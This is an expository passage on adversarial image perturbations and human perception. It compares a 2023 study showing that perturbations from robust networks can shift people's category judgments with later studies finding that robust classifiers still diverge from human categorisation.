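In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger experiment on photographs with 150,528 values each, the same number as the panda image. They altered each photograph by following the slopes of either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions. People recruited online then saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal groups, such as dog, bird or crab.

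The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of up to 30. Those generated using the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers, and random ones left the answers stable. Perturbations generated using a network trained to resist perturbations with a norm of up to 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular group, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in a real picture of the target group, within the same norm limit, had no such effect. Letting people view the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

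As with classifiers, a chosen change can therefore alter what people see in a picture when a random change of equal length cannot. But the changes that work on people are much larger. A perturbation of length 30 changes a typical pixel value by about 20 grey levels and is 11 times as long as the one added to the panda. Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use lengths of up to 3, and that the median distance between two natural pictures is about 130. People needed changes about twice as long as the robust networks did for the same effect. The experiment gives no reason to think that people would mistake the original altered panda for a gibbon.

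Adversarial training seems to make a network sensitive to some of the same changes as people. An attack on an ordinary network mostly exploits patterns that people ignore. Once training has removed the network's response to those patterns, an attacker has to alter features that people also use, such as the shape of an animal's head. If so, part of the difference between how people and networks classify images came from the training method, and better training can remove that part.

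*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, limits that conclusion. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers strongly disagreed. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two competing classes. On the pictures made to target it, each classifier matched a person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

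The two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture, so whenever one matched a person, the other did not, and the average agreement with people across all four classifiers had to be about 50%. The informative result is that no classifier matched people clearly more often than the others. A classifier with humanlike boundaries would have stood out. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, such a classifier matched people about 86% of the time.

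Their test of 17 other robust classifiers avoids this problem, because the researchers had not used these classifiers to make or select the pictures. On average, a classifier agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a different method and found a similar remaining difference between networks and people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made inputs that produced the same internal activity in a network as a natural picture or sound, and people often could not recognise these inputs. Changes to the networks made the inputs easier to recognise but did not remove the difference.

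These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues because the two experiments tested different kinds of images. Gaziv and colleagues started from photographs and changed them by a limited amount, in directions that a robust network supplied. Reznik and colleagues used the generator to produce pictures far from any photograph, where adversarial training gives the network no information about where a boundary should be. People still mostly agreed with one another about these pictures. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more closely, so raising robust accuracy on ImageNet above 62% would not necessarily bring the rest of a network's boundaries closer to human ones.
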